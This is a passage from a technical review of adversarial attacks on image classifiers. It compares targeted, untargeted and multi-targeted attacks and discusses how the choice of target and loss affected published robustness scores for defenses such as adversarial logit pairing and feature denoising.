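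The untargeted phase therefore contributes little. With SimBA on ResNet-50, it had no effect on the choice of class, because the method always locked onto the wrong class that ranked highest for the unperturbed image. Square Attack makes larger changes that disturb the ranking more, and it locked onto that class in 64% of runs. Testers can get most of the method's benefit by targeting the highest-ranked wrong class from the start, using the same logit ranking they use for gradient attacks.

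The lock often selects a different class from the oracle but performs almost as well. For SimBA and Square Attack, they selected the same class in only 35% to 75% of runs, depending on the network. Several of the highest-ranked classes must therefore be good enough targets, while a random one of the other 999 usually isn't.

Tariolle and Yger also measured the angle between SimBA's perturbations and the one from the oracle-targeted run. After 500 iterations, it was about 80 degrees for the untargeted perturbations and about 30 degrees for the locked ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if two runs share a random seed and a target, they try the same steps in the same order under the same rule and should end up close together whether or not the direction is a good one.

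### Why the margin loss already has a target

To raise the margin loss, an attack has to raise the leading wrong class's score relative to the true class's. A locked attack does nearly the same thing, but it fixes the wrong class once, while the margin loss uses whichever wrong class leads at each query. Both attacks push toward the same class as long as the leader stays the same.

If drift is what the lock cures, it should do nothing for an attack on the margin loss. Tariolle and Yger checked this with Square Attack on ResNet-50, now with 15,000 iterations:

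| Loss and mode | Success | Mean iterations | Median iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, lock | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
| Cross-entropy, oracle target | 99.0% | 1,865 | 640 |
| Margin, untargeted | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
| Margin, lock | 98.7% | 1,583 | 396 |

With the margin loss, success rates couldn't have shown a benefit from the lock, since an attack that succeeds 98.7% of the time has almost no failures left to fix. The iteration counts are more informative, and they rose slightly but not significantly with the lock. The margin rows also seem to cover fewer images than the others, since 98.7% is impossible with 100 images but fits 74 out of 75, and the statistical test used 74.

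With cross-entropy, the lock more than doubled the median number of iterations. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to the 13 extra images on which the attack succeeded, which were difficult and so raised the median. That can't be the whole explanation, because the margin loss had an equally high success rate with a median of only 366. The lock probably also slows the attack on some easy images.

An attacker who can use the margin loss therefore has little reason to use the lock. Tariolle and Yger argue that the lock still has a place because the margin loss needs logits at every query, while the lock only needs to know once which class is leading. But the probabilities are enough to compute the margin. Write $p_t$ for the leading wrong class's probability and $p_y$ for the true class's:

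$$\log p_t - \log p_y = z_t - z_y$$

Any attack with access to all the class probabilities, including SimBA, could use the margin loss as its rule. The locked attack also needs more than a ranking of the classes, because it uses its target's probability at every query. The tests of the margin loss used only Square Attack, so they don't show whether it would help SimBA as much as the lock does.

The lock did not help Bandits either. Its overall success rate fell from 37% to 34%, which is not a significant change. They take this as further support, arguing that a gradient estimate already gives the search a direction. The argument is less convincing here because that direction is through the space of images, and if the loss depends only on the true class, the estimate does not favor any particular competing class.

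The lock also doesn't fix the margin loss's tendency to push the attack toward an unreachable class. In the one-input example from the theory section, the unreachable class is the leading wrong class at the start, so a locked attack would choose it and fail every time.

### No gain on two robust networks

Tariolle and Yger repeated the test on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with 50 images. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, with no significant difference between the three modes. On the robust ResNet-50, 21 or 22 images survived in each mode, and they were nearly the same images.

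Their explanation is that adversarial training leaves few images of medium difficulty. On the standard ResNet-50, many images take between 100 and 5,000 iterations to attack, so a better-aimed search can save iterations. On the robust one, the attack on most images either succeeds within 100 iterations or never succeeds, and only nine or ten images lie in between. They regard the images that are never successfully attacked as impossible to attack within the budget.

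The data fit this account but don't establish it. On the standard ResNet-50, much of the lock's benefit came from images that the untargeted attack had also failed to fool within its budget, yet those images could be attacked successfully. The surviving images on the robust network may likewise have adversarial examples that neither search finds. A strong gradient attack on them would test this directly.

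Targets make gradient attacks on robust networks more effective. With equal numbers of steps, Gowal and colleagues found improvements of about half a percentage point on two CIFAR-10 networks. Fifty images are far too few to detect an effect of that size, since each image accounts for two percentage points. Even if the lock fooled an extra 2.75% of images, there would be a one-in-four chance of seeing no extra success in the sample.

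If the lock made the attack succeed on one more of the 50 images and caused no new failures, the 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from roughly zero to 11 points. A gain like SimBA's 27 points on the standard ResNet-50 is therefore very unlikely. The lock also restricts the attack to one class, usually one that the untargeted search was already approaching, while a multi-targeted attack gains by trying classes that the untargeted search neglects.

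### Target choice in other recent attacks

Other attacks from 2026 mostly take the target as given. *STROKE* (2026), which draws colored strokes on an image, lowers the true class's confidence in its untargeted form and picks a random class for each image in its targeted form. The ResNet-50 evidence suggests that lowering the true class's confidence can allow drift. *GuidedRay* (2026) attacks networks that return only a label. It uses an image from the target class to find a promising direction, which worked better than using an image from another class, but it also picks the target at random.

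In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) choose the target adaptively. They run six score-based attacks inside a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. At every query, the attack raises the probability of whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability. Optionally, the diffusion model also steers the image toward that class, which takes one more query per step.

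This steering lowered average accuracy on eleven ImageNet networks by 4.1 to 15.3 points, depending on the attack and the settings. It also strengthened the attacks on four adversarially trained networks, where the strongest of the six attacks cut accuracy to 15.5% without steering and 9.0% with it. These attacks have no ε limit on pixel changes, so these accuracies cannot be compared with the robust accuracies in earlier sections.

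The gain is consistent with the null result on robust networks, because the attack already pushes the image toward the leading wrong class without steering. Steering adds information from the diffusion model about what that class looks like. Chen and colleagues note that strong steering can put features of the competing class into the picture. If a cat picture starts to look like a dog, the label "dog" is weaker evidence of an error.

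## Re-tests of published defenses

Most published robustness scores come from researchers who built the defense and chose the attack used to test it. In 2020, two groups re-tested dozens of these defenses with their own attacks, and nearly every score fell. Both groups used multi-targeted attacks, but they also changed the losses, step sizes and search methods, so targeting explains only part of the drop.

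### What AutoAttack combines

The larger of the two re-tests used AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if the network withstands all four of its attacks:

| Attack | What it optimizes | Target classes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Cross-entropy loss | None | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD | Targeted ratio loss | Nine highest logits | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| FAB | Size of the change | Nine highest logits | Nine runs of 100 steps |
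| Square Attack | Margin loss, without gradients | None | 5,000 queries |

Croce and Hein made the two middle attacks targeted because the targeted versions usually found more errors, and because untargeted FAB takes too much computation when there are many classes.

AutoAttack keeps its cross-entropy attack untargeted partly because that attack worked best on defenses with random components. Such a defense can classify the same image differently each time, so an attack has to make it err most of the time. The cross-entropy attack suits this because it keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first error. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted ratio loss in all nine tests on six randomized networks, three of which were attacked at two budgets. Even with both APGD attacks untargeted, AutoAttack's robust accuracy in these tests was 5.9 to 37.7 points below the published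 figures.

The ratio loss is the rescaled margin loss from the earlier sections. Write $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest logits:

$$\text{ratio loss} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For the cat picture with logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog, the loss is −1/3. It is between −1 and 0 when the prediction is correct and positive when the prediction is wrong. Multiplying every logit by the same constant does not change the loss.

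The denominator also changes the direction of the search. The margin loss gives equal weight to raising the dog logit and lowering the cat logit, and no weight to the frog logit. The gradient of the ratio loss raises dog, lowers cat and lowers frog with weights of 3, 2 and 1, so it gives more weight to raising the leading wrong class than to lowering the true one. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of emphasis helped on networks with very uneven gradients.

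### Forty-nine networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent defense papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The median drop was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 networks dropped by more than 10 points, and 8 of those by more than 30.

AutoAttack measured 52.84% robust accuracy on the one exception, where the defenders had reported 52.81%. They had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Those numbers match Gowal and colleagues' multi-targeted attack with 20 runs toward each of nine classes, so it was probably the same attack. Uesato and colleagues' 106-layer network, whose published 56.30% also came from a multi-targeted attack, lost 0.27 points under AutoAttack. The other 23 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 each lost at least 2.45 points.

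Most of the other defenses' published scores were too high even by the standard of a good untargeted attack, so the lack of targeted attacks doesn't fully explain the errors. Croce and Hein also ran untargeted APGD with five restarts on the cross-entropy, margin and ratio losses. On 22 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, at least one of these runs gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The three exceptions include the two networks with the 36,000-step evaluations.

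Untargeted attacks were also enough to expose the largest drops, although targeting often lowered the score further. Of the 13 networks that lost more than 10 points under AutoAttack, 12 also lost more than 10 under untargeted APGD with one of the three losses. The thirteenth, by Kim and Wang, lost 8.8 points under untargeted APGD and more than 18 under untargeted FAB.

Scored separately, AutoAttack's untargeted cross-entropy attack beat the published figure on 21 of the 49 networks, and its targeted APGD attack did so on 45. Targeting may not account for all of the difference, because the targeted attack also uses a different loss and nine times as many steps.

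Across the 43 networks with $\ell_\infty$ budgets, changing only the loss of untargeted APGD, from cross-entropy to the ratio loss, lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. The step-size rule mattered less. APGD's average was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than that of the best fixed-step PGD, depending on the loss.

### Four networks, four causes

Scores for four networks show how much the causes varied: Zhang and Xu's network, trained with adversarial interpolation; a network that Pang and colleagues trained with a replacement for the cross-entropy loss; the 106-layer network of Uesato and colleagues; and a network by Xiao and colleagues with an unusual activation function. These are their robust accuracies in percent. Each APGD run took 100 steps, with five restarts for the untargeted losses and one run toward each of nine classes for the targeted loss.

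| Network | Published | Cross-entropy | Margin | Ratio | Targeted ratio | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 69.36 | 64.4 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 85.58 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Uesato and colleagues | 56.30 | 59.86 | 61.13 | 62.03 | 56.27 | 56.03 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 32.38 | 32.09 | 31.27 | 32.34 | 18.50 |

(AutoAttack's own cross-entropy attack has no restarts and is weaker on these networks. It left 71.40%, 89.48%, 60.17% and 39.99%.)

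On Zhang and Xu's network, replacing cross-entropy with the ratio loss lowered robust accuracy by 20 points, and targeting lowered it by another 12. This split depends on the order of the changes, and Croce and Hein did not run a targeted attack with cross-entropy. Untargeted FAB also found most of the remaining errors, leaving robust accuracy at 40.36%. Step size had a large effect on ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, which left robust accuracy at 71.69% with steps of ε/10 and 62.52% with steps of 2ε.

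The attack's loss function explains nearly all of the apparent robustness of Pang and colleagues' network. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the network converts an image into a list of numbers and picks the class whose fixed reference point is nearest. Each class's logit is minus the distance to its point. The highest logit tends to be near 0 and the others near −200, so the wrong classes have practically no probability and cross-entropy has practically no gradient.

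Tramèr and colleagues broke this defense with a multi-targeted attack that moved the image toward each wrong class's reference point in turn, reducing robust accuracy to less than 0.5%. As an exercise for readers, they asked whether PGD on the margin loss could also bring the accuracy toward zero. Croce and Hein's results show that it can, since ordinary untargeted PGD on this loss left less than 2% robust accuracy with every step size they tried. The attack needed a loss that compares the logits directly but didn't need targets.

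Uesato and colleagues' network provides the clearest evidence for targeting. Targeting lowered robust accuracy by 5.76 points compared with the untargeted ratio loss and by 3.59 points compared with cross-entropy. A better loss can't explain this drop, because the ratio loss was the weakest of the three untargeted losses on this network. Untargeted FAB left robust accuracy at 58.20%, which closes a little under half of the gap between cross-entropy and the targeted attack.

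On Xiao and colleagues' network, targeted attacks were slightly less effective than untargeted ones. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the logits jump and the gradient is accurate only in a very small region. FAB found no errors. Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy, and a longer version with ten restarts of 10,000 queries each left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

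Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network with the same defense, for which Xiao and colleagues had reported 50.0% robust accuracy. The attack smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations of the current image at each step. After 100 steps with an untargeted cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy was 0.16%.

### A defense with one detector per class

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defenses, designing a separate attack for each. Every time, they found robustness substantially lower than claimed. In one case, they used a multi-targeted attack because a good targeted loss was easier to write than a good untargeted one.

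Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) proposed the defense in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. For CIFAR-10, it uses ten detectors, one per class. The cat detector, for example, learns to give high scores to ordinary cat pictures and low scores to perturbed pictures from the other classes. The training is asymmetrical because it perturbs only the pictures from other classes.

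Yin and colleagues used the detectors in two systems:

- **The integrated classifier** also contains an ordinary network, which predicts a class. The detector for that class then scores the image, and the system rejects the image if the score is below a threshold.
- **The generative classifier** has only the detectors. It predicts the class with the highest detector score and rejects the image if even that score is too low.

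Rejecting a perturbed image counts as a correct response. An attack therefore has to cause a wrong prediction that the system also accepts.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to resist their attacks because it was simple and Yin and colleagues had tested it with attacks designed for it. To attack the integrated classifier, Tramèr and colleagues first raised the margin loss until the ordinary network made an error, then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. They had already discarded another loss because the search tended to get stuck while the detector scores were still very low.

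The problem is in the second stage. Suppose the network now calls the cat picture a dog, the dog detector gives it −5, the frog detector gives it −1, and the threshold is 0. The attack raises the frog score because it is higher. But the system consults only the dog detector, so it still rejects the image even if the frog score reaches +2. (Tramèr and colleagues describe the loss as raising every detector's score. The formula raises only the highest one at each step, but this can waste the perturbation budget in the same way.)

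The attack on the generative classifier had a related fault. It raised the highest detector score among the wrong classes, but its loss left out the true class's score. If an attack on a cat image raises the dog score from 1 to 3 and the cat score from 3 to 5, the loss improves by 2 but the classifier still predicts cat.

One possible repair for the integrated classifier is still untargeted: after the first error, raise the detector score of whichever class the network currently predicts. Tramèr and colleagues considered this but disliked it, because the prediction might later switch from dog to frog and waste the work on the dog detector. They fixed a target class $t$ instead. With $z$ for the ordinary network's logits, $h_t$ for the target's detector score and $\kappa$ for a small positive constant, the attack works as follows:

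1. Compute $L_t = z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i$, the target's lead over all other classes.
2. If $L_t$ is below $\kappa$, take a step that raises $L_t$.
3. Otherwise, take a step that raises $h_t$.
4. Repeat for 100 steps, then do the same for the next target class. Keep the best result from the nine runs.

In this attack, the target class's logit must exceed those of all other classes, not just that of the true class as in the usual multi-targeted attack, because the integrated classifier uses the target's detector only when the network predicts the target. For the generative classifier, the attack is the same but uses detector scores instead of logits.

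With thresholds that wrongly rejected 5% of unperturbed images, the multi-targeted attack lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 30% to 11% for the integrated classifier and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered robust accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

The new attack uses a target and also corrects the faulty objective, so these drops of 19 and 18 points reflect both changes. Tramèr and colleagues give no score for the corrected untargeted loss, which would have separated the two effects. Their results do support a practical argument for targeted attacks. Once the target is fixed, the attacker knows which detector has to accept the image and can use a simple loss.

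### What a lower score proves

If a new attack stays within the same perturbation budget on the same network and images but gives a lower score, the published score was too high. Anyone can check this by running the new adversarial examples through the network. When the two attacks differ in several ways, it is harder to tell why the score fell.

Verma and Swami's defense, another of the 13, combined several networks so that their joint output worked like an error-correcting code. They reported 57% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues first removed some numerically unstable functions and switched to the margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then attacked each of the nine wrong classes, used five random starts per class, and counted any error that occurred during a run, which together brought accuracy below 5%. The first changes account for at least 37 points of the total drop.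 Because the last three changes were tested only together, targeting's share of the remaining drop is unknown.

The re-tests sometimes used untargeted attacks. For a defense that compresses images before classifying them, an untargeted attack was chosen because it was ten times faster and matched the original evaluation. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network, so a targeted attack could have revealed little more.

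Gowal and colleagues' equal-step tests isolate the effect of targeting much better than the re-tests do, and the gains there were only about half a point. The 20- and 30-point drops in the re-tests mostly reflect larger faults in the original evaluations.

A re-test can also miss errors. Tramèr and colleagues studied four defenses that Croce and Hein had attacked with AutoAttack, and completely broke two that AutoAttack had only partially broken. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, so no fixed set of attacks is sufficient. AutoAttack also can't directly test many defenses that reject suspicious images, including the one by Yin and colleagues.

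### How researchers test defenses now

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues deal with this problem in *RobustBench* by accepting only defenses that meet three conditions. The network must have gradients that are in general nonzero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. They say that defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust, except for some with mathematical guarantees.

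AutoAttack is the standard test for the networks that qualify, so every standard score includes up to 18 targeted runs per image. Using MALT's ranking to choose the target classes instead lowered nine of these scores by at most 0.07 points. Croce and colleagues also invite other researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular defense, especially where AutoAttack flags that its score may be too high. They want to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

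In May 2026, the top network on their CIFAR-10 list for a perturbation budget of 8/255 was from 2024. It had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classified 93.68% of unperturbed images correctly. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 re-test at that budget, with a robust accuracy of 59.53%, ranked 35th. A network with ordinary training had a robust accuracy of 0%.

Researchers also use AutoAttack outside the leaderboard. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses it to score 18 networks and compares their robustness with the geometry of the images each network confidently assigns to each class. The paper describes the scores as upper bounds on the networks' robustness.

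Very large comparisons sometimes use simpler attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured the robustness of 326 ImageNet models with PGD and with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. It reports that a comparison with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. The study examines how training methods and network designs affect robustness across many models, and a weak attack can be enough for that if it overestimates the robustness of most models by similar amounts. It is less suitable for deciding whether one new defense is a percentage point more robust than another.

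## Published claims scored with one random target class

The published scores of some well-known ImageNet defenses come from a much easier test than AutoAttack. For each image, the tester picks one of the 999 wrong classes at random and tries to make the network predict that class. Carlini and Wagner described this as the average case in 2016. A network can pass this test and still misclassify most images under an untargeted attack.

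### The case for random targets

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defenses from a single conference. They used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but random targets on ImageNet, because many ImageNet classes are so alike that confusing them may not matter. Their example is a German shepherd that the network labels a Doberman. An untargeted attack can settle for an error like that, while a random target usually demands a larger one. (It doesn't always. If 100 of the 1,000 classes were dog breeds, about one random target in ten for a dog picture would be another breed.)

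Random targets also suit a tester worried about attackers who want a specific wrong answer. The tester can't know which answer that will be, so a random draw estimates the average risk.

Making a network output a randomly chosen wrong class is harder than causing just any error, so a successful attack is stronger evidence that a defense fails. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of two ImageNet defenses to 0% this way. The same difficulty weakens a defender's evidence, because the network may resist the one class drawn and fail on many of the other 998 wrong classes. In the final version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues note that a defender's harder task is to argue robustness to untargeted attacks. The corresponding passage in the version they posted in February 2018 recommends random targets without this qualification.

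In 2026, attack papers such as STROKE and GuidedRay still use random targets, while RobustBench counts any wrong class as an error.

### Missing the target is not the same as being right

After a random-target attack, the network may give the correct class, the target, or some other wrong class. Accuracy under attack is the share of images still classified correctly, and the attack's success rate is the share classified as the target. The two need not add up to 100%, because images assigned to another wrong class count toward neither. Subtracting the success rate from 100% therefore gives at least the accuracy, and sometimes a far higher number.

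Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, report both random-target and untargeted scores for ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-152 with a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each training image. At a budget of 4/255, random-target attacks succeeded on 0.40% of the images, or four of the 1,000 they tested. The network misclassified 27.30% of the images before any attack, so the 0.40% success rate does not mean 99.60% robustness. Under an untargeted attack, its accuracy was 47.00%.

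So the untargeted attack broke 257 images that the network had classified correctly, while the random-target attack reached its goal on four. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If a random target works on 0.40% of images, the attack can produce on average about 0.004 × 999, or four, of the wrong classes per image. Four classes out of 999 are almost impossible to hit with a single random draw, but an attacker who accepts any error needs only one. (With so few successes, the true average could be anywhere from about one to ten.)

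The same comparison covers ordinary adversarial training and a network with extra denoising layers, and it includes a larger budget:

| Network | Budget | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Random-target success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.20% | 39.70% | 0.50% |
| Denoising layers | 4/255 | 69.70% | 38.90% | 0.40% |
| Local linearization | 4/255 | 72.70% | 47.00% | 0.40% |
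| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.10% | 6.30% | 40.00% |
| Denoising layers | 16/255 | 66.80% | 7.50% | 38.00% |
| Local linearization | 16/255 | 51.20% | 6.10% | 43.80% |

At 4/255, the success rates of random-target attacks on the networks differ by only one image in 1,000, although the networks' accuracies under untargeted attack differ by up to 8.1 points. At 16/255, the untargeted scores are all below 8%, and the random-target scores can vary more. This may be part of why the convention appealed to ImageNet researchers, who commonly used the larger budget. Qin and colleagues suspect that 16/255 is too large, because the perturbed images appeared to contain parts of objects from other classes. A person might therefore no longer agree that the original label was the only right answer.

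Even 47.00% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Qin and colleagues didn't run their multi-targeted attack on ImageNet, because going through 1,000 labels could take several days on 50 GPUs. On twelve CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 0.9 to 5.5 points lower under that attack than under the untargeted one. The choice of attack also changed which training method ranked higher for one architecture. Adversarial training (55.26%) was slightly ahead of local linearization (54.95%) under the untargeted attack, but clearly behind under the multi-targeted attack, with 49.79% against 52.81%. In Croce and Hein's re-test, AutoAttack lowered every published score except that 52.81%.

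### Random targets on CIFAR-10

With only nine wrong classes, a random draw is much more likely to pick one that the attack can reach. The resulting score can still be far too high. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, attacked their CIFAR-10 network in three ways and reported its accuracy under each:

| PGD attack | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
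| Untargeted | 53.98% | 53.02% |
| Random target | 70.24% | 70.11% |
| Least likely class as target | 73.08% | 73.05% |

All of these figures are accuracies, so an image counts as broken if the attack pushes it into any wrong class, even one other than the target. The network classified about 79% of unperturbed images correctly. The untargeted attack therefore broke about 26 of every 100 images, and the random-target attack broke about nine. The random-target score alone overestimates the network's robust accuracy by at least 17 points.

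Targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability found even fewer errors than targeting a random class. Doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points for the random target and 0.03 for the least likely one, compared with 0.96 for the untargeted attack. Extra steps help little if the attack can't reach the chosen class.

Results like these have led some researchers to conclude that targeted attacks are weak in general. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, compared targeted and untargeted attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. PGD left 44.9% accuracy with random targets and 10.9% without a target. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the figures were 84.0% and 8.5%. Lindqvist concludes, contrary to Carlini and Wagner, that targeted attacks are much weaker, and uses untargeted attacks for the main tests.

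The PGD result shows that attacking one random target is a poor way to look for errors. It doesn't show what happens when the attacker tries all nine target classes and counts a success on any of them. The result is also consistent with Carlini and Wagner's view that causing a specific wrong answer is harder than causing any wrong answer.

The 84.0% is harder to believe. The targeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.0%, yet it had reached every target on every image when tested on Carlini and Wagner's own undefended CIFAR-10 network. A variant set to produce more confident errors raised the accuracy to 85.7%, so the attack probably had a fault in its setup.

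Lindqvist's choice of untargeted attacks also matters for the defense in the same paper. The network is trained on every image with two labels, such as "cat" and a duplicate "cat" label. It has 20 outputs for ten classes, and a final layer adds each pair together. Lindqvist ran an adaptive attack on the 20-output version, without the final layer, and then tested the full network on the resulting images. It classified 84.7% correctly under one form of Carlini and Wagner's attack. However, an untargeted attack on the 20 outputs can count a switch from "cat" to the duplicate "cat" as a success, which the final layer then turns back into a correct answer. A targeted attack toward "dog" would not count that switch as a success. Some untargeted attacks did break the defense, since ordinary PGD on the full network left only 7.1% accuracy.

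### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is the best-known defense scored only with targeted attacks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between a network's logits for an image and for a perturbed copy. The idea is that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give both images the same label, but doesn't teach it that the images are nearly the same.

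"Adversarial Logit Pairing" used targeted attacks for training and for all its ImageNet scores, citing Athalye and colleagues' recommendation and the problem that an untargeted attack can succeed by turning one dog breed into a similar one. Its eight evaluation attacks aimed at either a random class or the least likely one, took at most ten steps, and could change each color value by up to 16/255. The lowest accuracy under any of these attacks was 27.9% with logit pairing, 3.9% with adversarial training alone, and 1.5% for the best earlier defense.

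In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) re-tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the budget and the random targets but let PGD run for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%. The network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images and some other wrong class for the remaining 0.8%. Just raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the evaluation code that came with the network reduced accuracy significantly.

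The claim therefore failed under a targeted attack, the kind of attack it covered. Engstrom and colleagues separately plotted untargeted attacks, which cut accuracy to 0.1%, but they didn't count this result against the claim because Kannan and colleagues had never claimed robustness to untargeted attacks. The convention had allowed a weaker claim than robust accuracy, and attacks with few steps had made even that claim look true. Plots showed that the loss surface around some images was bumpier than an undefended network's, and the attack needed more steps to cross it.

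Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom's team that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released network is not robust and casts strong doubt on the 27.9%, but it is not a direct re-test of that figure. The released network was also trained with logit pairing on clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues' paper mainly recommends combining logit pairing with adversarial training on a half-and-half mix of clean and perturbed images.

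Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested that combination too. They used Tiny ImageNet, with random targets throughout and the same budget. The first row is another network that Kannan and colleagues released, and Mosbach and colleagues trained the rest:

| Training | No attack | 10 steps, one start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
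|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing only (released) | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half perturbed images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half perturbed images, logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All perturbed images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| All perturbed images, logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released network looks the most robust of the five after ten steps but is the least robust under the long attack. The target was random in both tests, so the reversal must come from the strength of the search. With the recommended half-and-half training, logit pairing still added 4.1 points under the long attack, far less than the 24 points that Kannan and colleagues reported on the full ImageNet. With fully adversarial training, it added 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 4.2 points.

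These re-tests can't show how much a switch to untargeted scoring would have changed the original claim. The long targeted attack had already reduced the released network's accuracy to 0.6%, so an untargeted attack could lower it by at most another 0.6 points. The difference can be very large on a network that is robust to random targets, such as the one Qin and colleagues trained for 4/255.

The choice of target also affected training. Kannan and colleagues trained on images perturbed toward a chosen wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues objected that adversarial training is supposed to use the perturbation that harms the correct answer most, and that the advice to test attacks with random targets did not apply to training a defense. Mosbach and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training with untargeted attacks gave higher accuracy under attack.

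### Feature denoising

A second ImageNet defense does appear to be more robust to random-target attacks, but that advantage disappears when any misclassification counts as a successful attack. In 2018, Xie and colleagues added layers to a ResNet-152 that remove noise from the network's internal representation of the image. They adversarially trained this network and a plain ResNet-152, both against random targets with perturbations of up to 16/255. Gowal and colleagues recount that the denoising network was more robust than the plain one to random-target attacks.

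In the ImageNet tests described earlier, it also seemed ahead under ordinary PGD, but not under the multi-targeted attack. Gowal and colleagues note in a footnote that this doesn't necessarily conflict with Xie and colleagues' results, which came from random-target rather than untargeted attacks.

The estimate of reachable classes shows how this could happen. Qin and colleagues tested the same two published networks at 16/255, and the random-target attack succeeded on 40.00% of images for the plain network and 38.00% for the denoising one, or an average of about 400 and 380 reachable wrong classes per image. If denoising layers put 20 of an image's 400 reachable classes out of reach, a random target is less likely to succeed, but the image is still easy to misclassify and would count toward robust accuracy only if no wrong class were reachable.

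Ordinary PGD may have favored the denoising network for a related reason. In the theory section's linear simulations, PGD missed more errors when fewer classes were reachable. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising network has fewer reachable classes than the plain network, which would make PGD overestimate its robustness more. They didn't count the reachable classes on either network, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

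In Qin and colleagues' tests, the denoising network led by only 20 images out of 1,000 under random targets and 12 under the untargeted attack. Its lead without any attack was larger, at 2.7 points, or 27 images per 1,000.

### Attackers who accept several classes

The dog-breed argument is a good reason not to treat every error alike, but a random target is a crude way to act on it. The tester could instead list the errors that matter and let the attacker cause any of them. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a separate score.

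An attacker who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly gains nothing from turning a 60 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign, so an untargeted attack, which counts that error, may overstate the danger. An attack on one random class may understate it, because "stop", "no entry", "no vehicles" or a limit of 20 or 30 km/h would all work. Group-based robustness measures how often the network resists every error on a list of classes that would serve the attacker, and the list can differ for each true class. The score equals ordinary targeted robustness if the list holds one class, and untargeted robustness if it holds every wrong class.

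For an ImageNet picture of a German shepherd, a tester could count only non-dog classes as errors. A prediction of Doberman would then not count, but the attacker could still choose whichever serious error was easiest, which random-target scoring does not allow.

The most thorough way to measure group-based robustness is a multi-targeted attack on the classes in the list, which Lin and colleagues use as their reference. Its cost grows with the length of the list, so they also propose two losses that pursue the whole list in one run. Write $T$ for the list and define the shortfall of a listed class $t$ as the total amount by which unlisted classes beat it:

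$$u_t = \sum_{i \notin T} \max(0,\ z_i - z_t)$$

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to break ties. The attack succeeds once any listed class has a shortfall of zero. If the logits are 4 for the 60 km/h sign, 3 for the 80 km/h sign, 2 for "stop" and 1 for "no entry", and we ignore all other classes, the shortfall is 3 for "stop" and 5 for "no entry".

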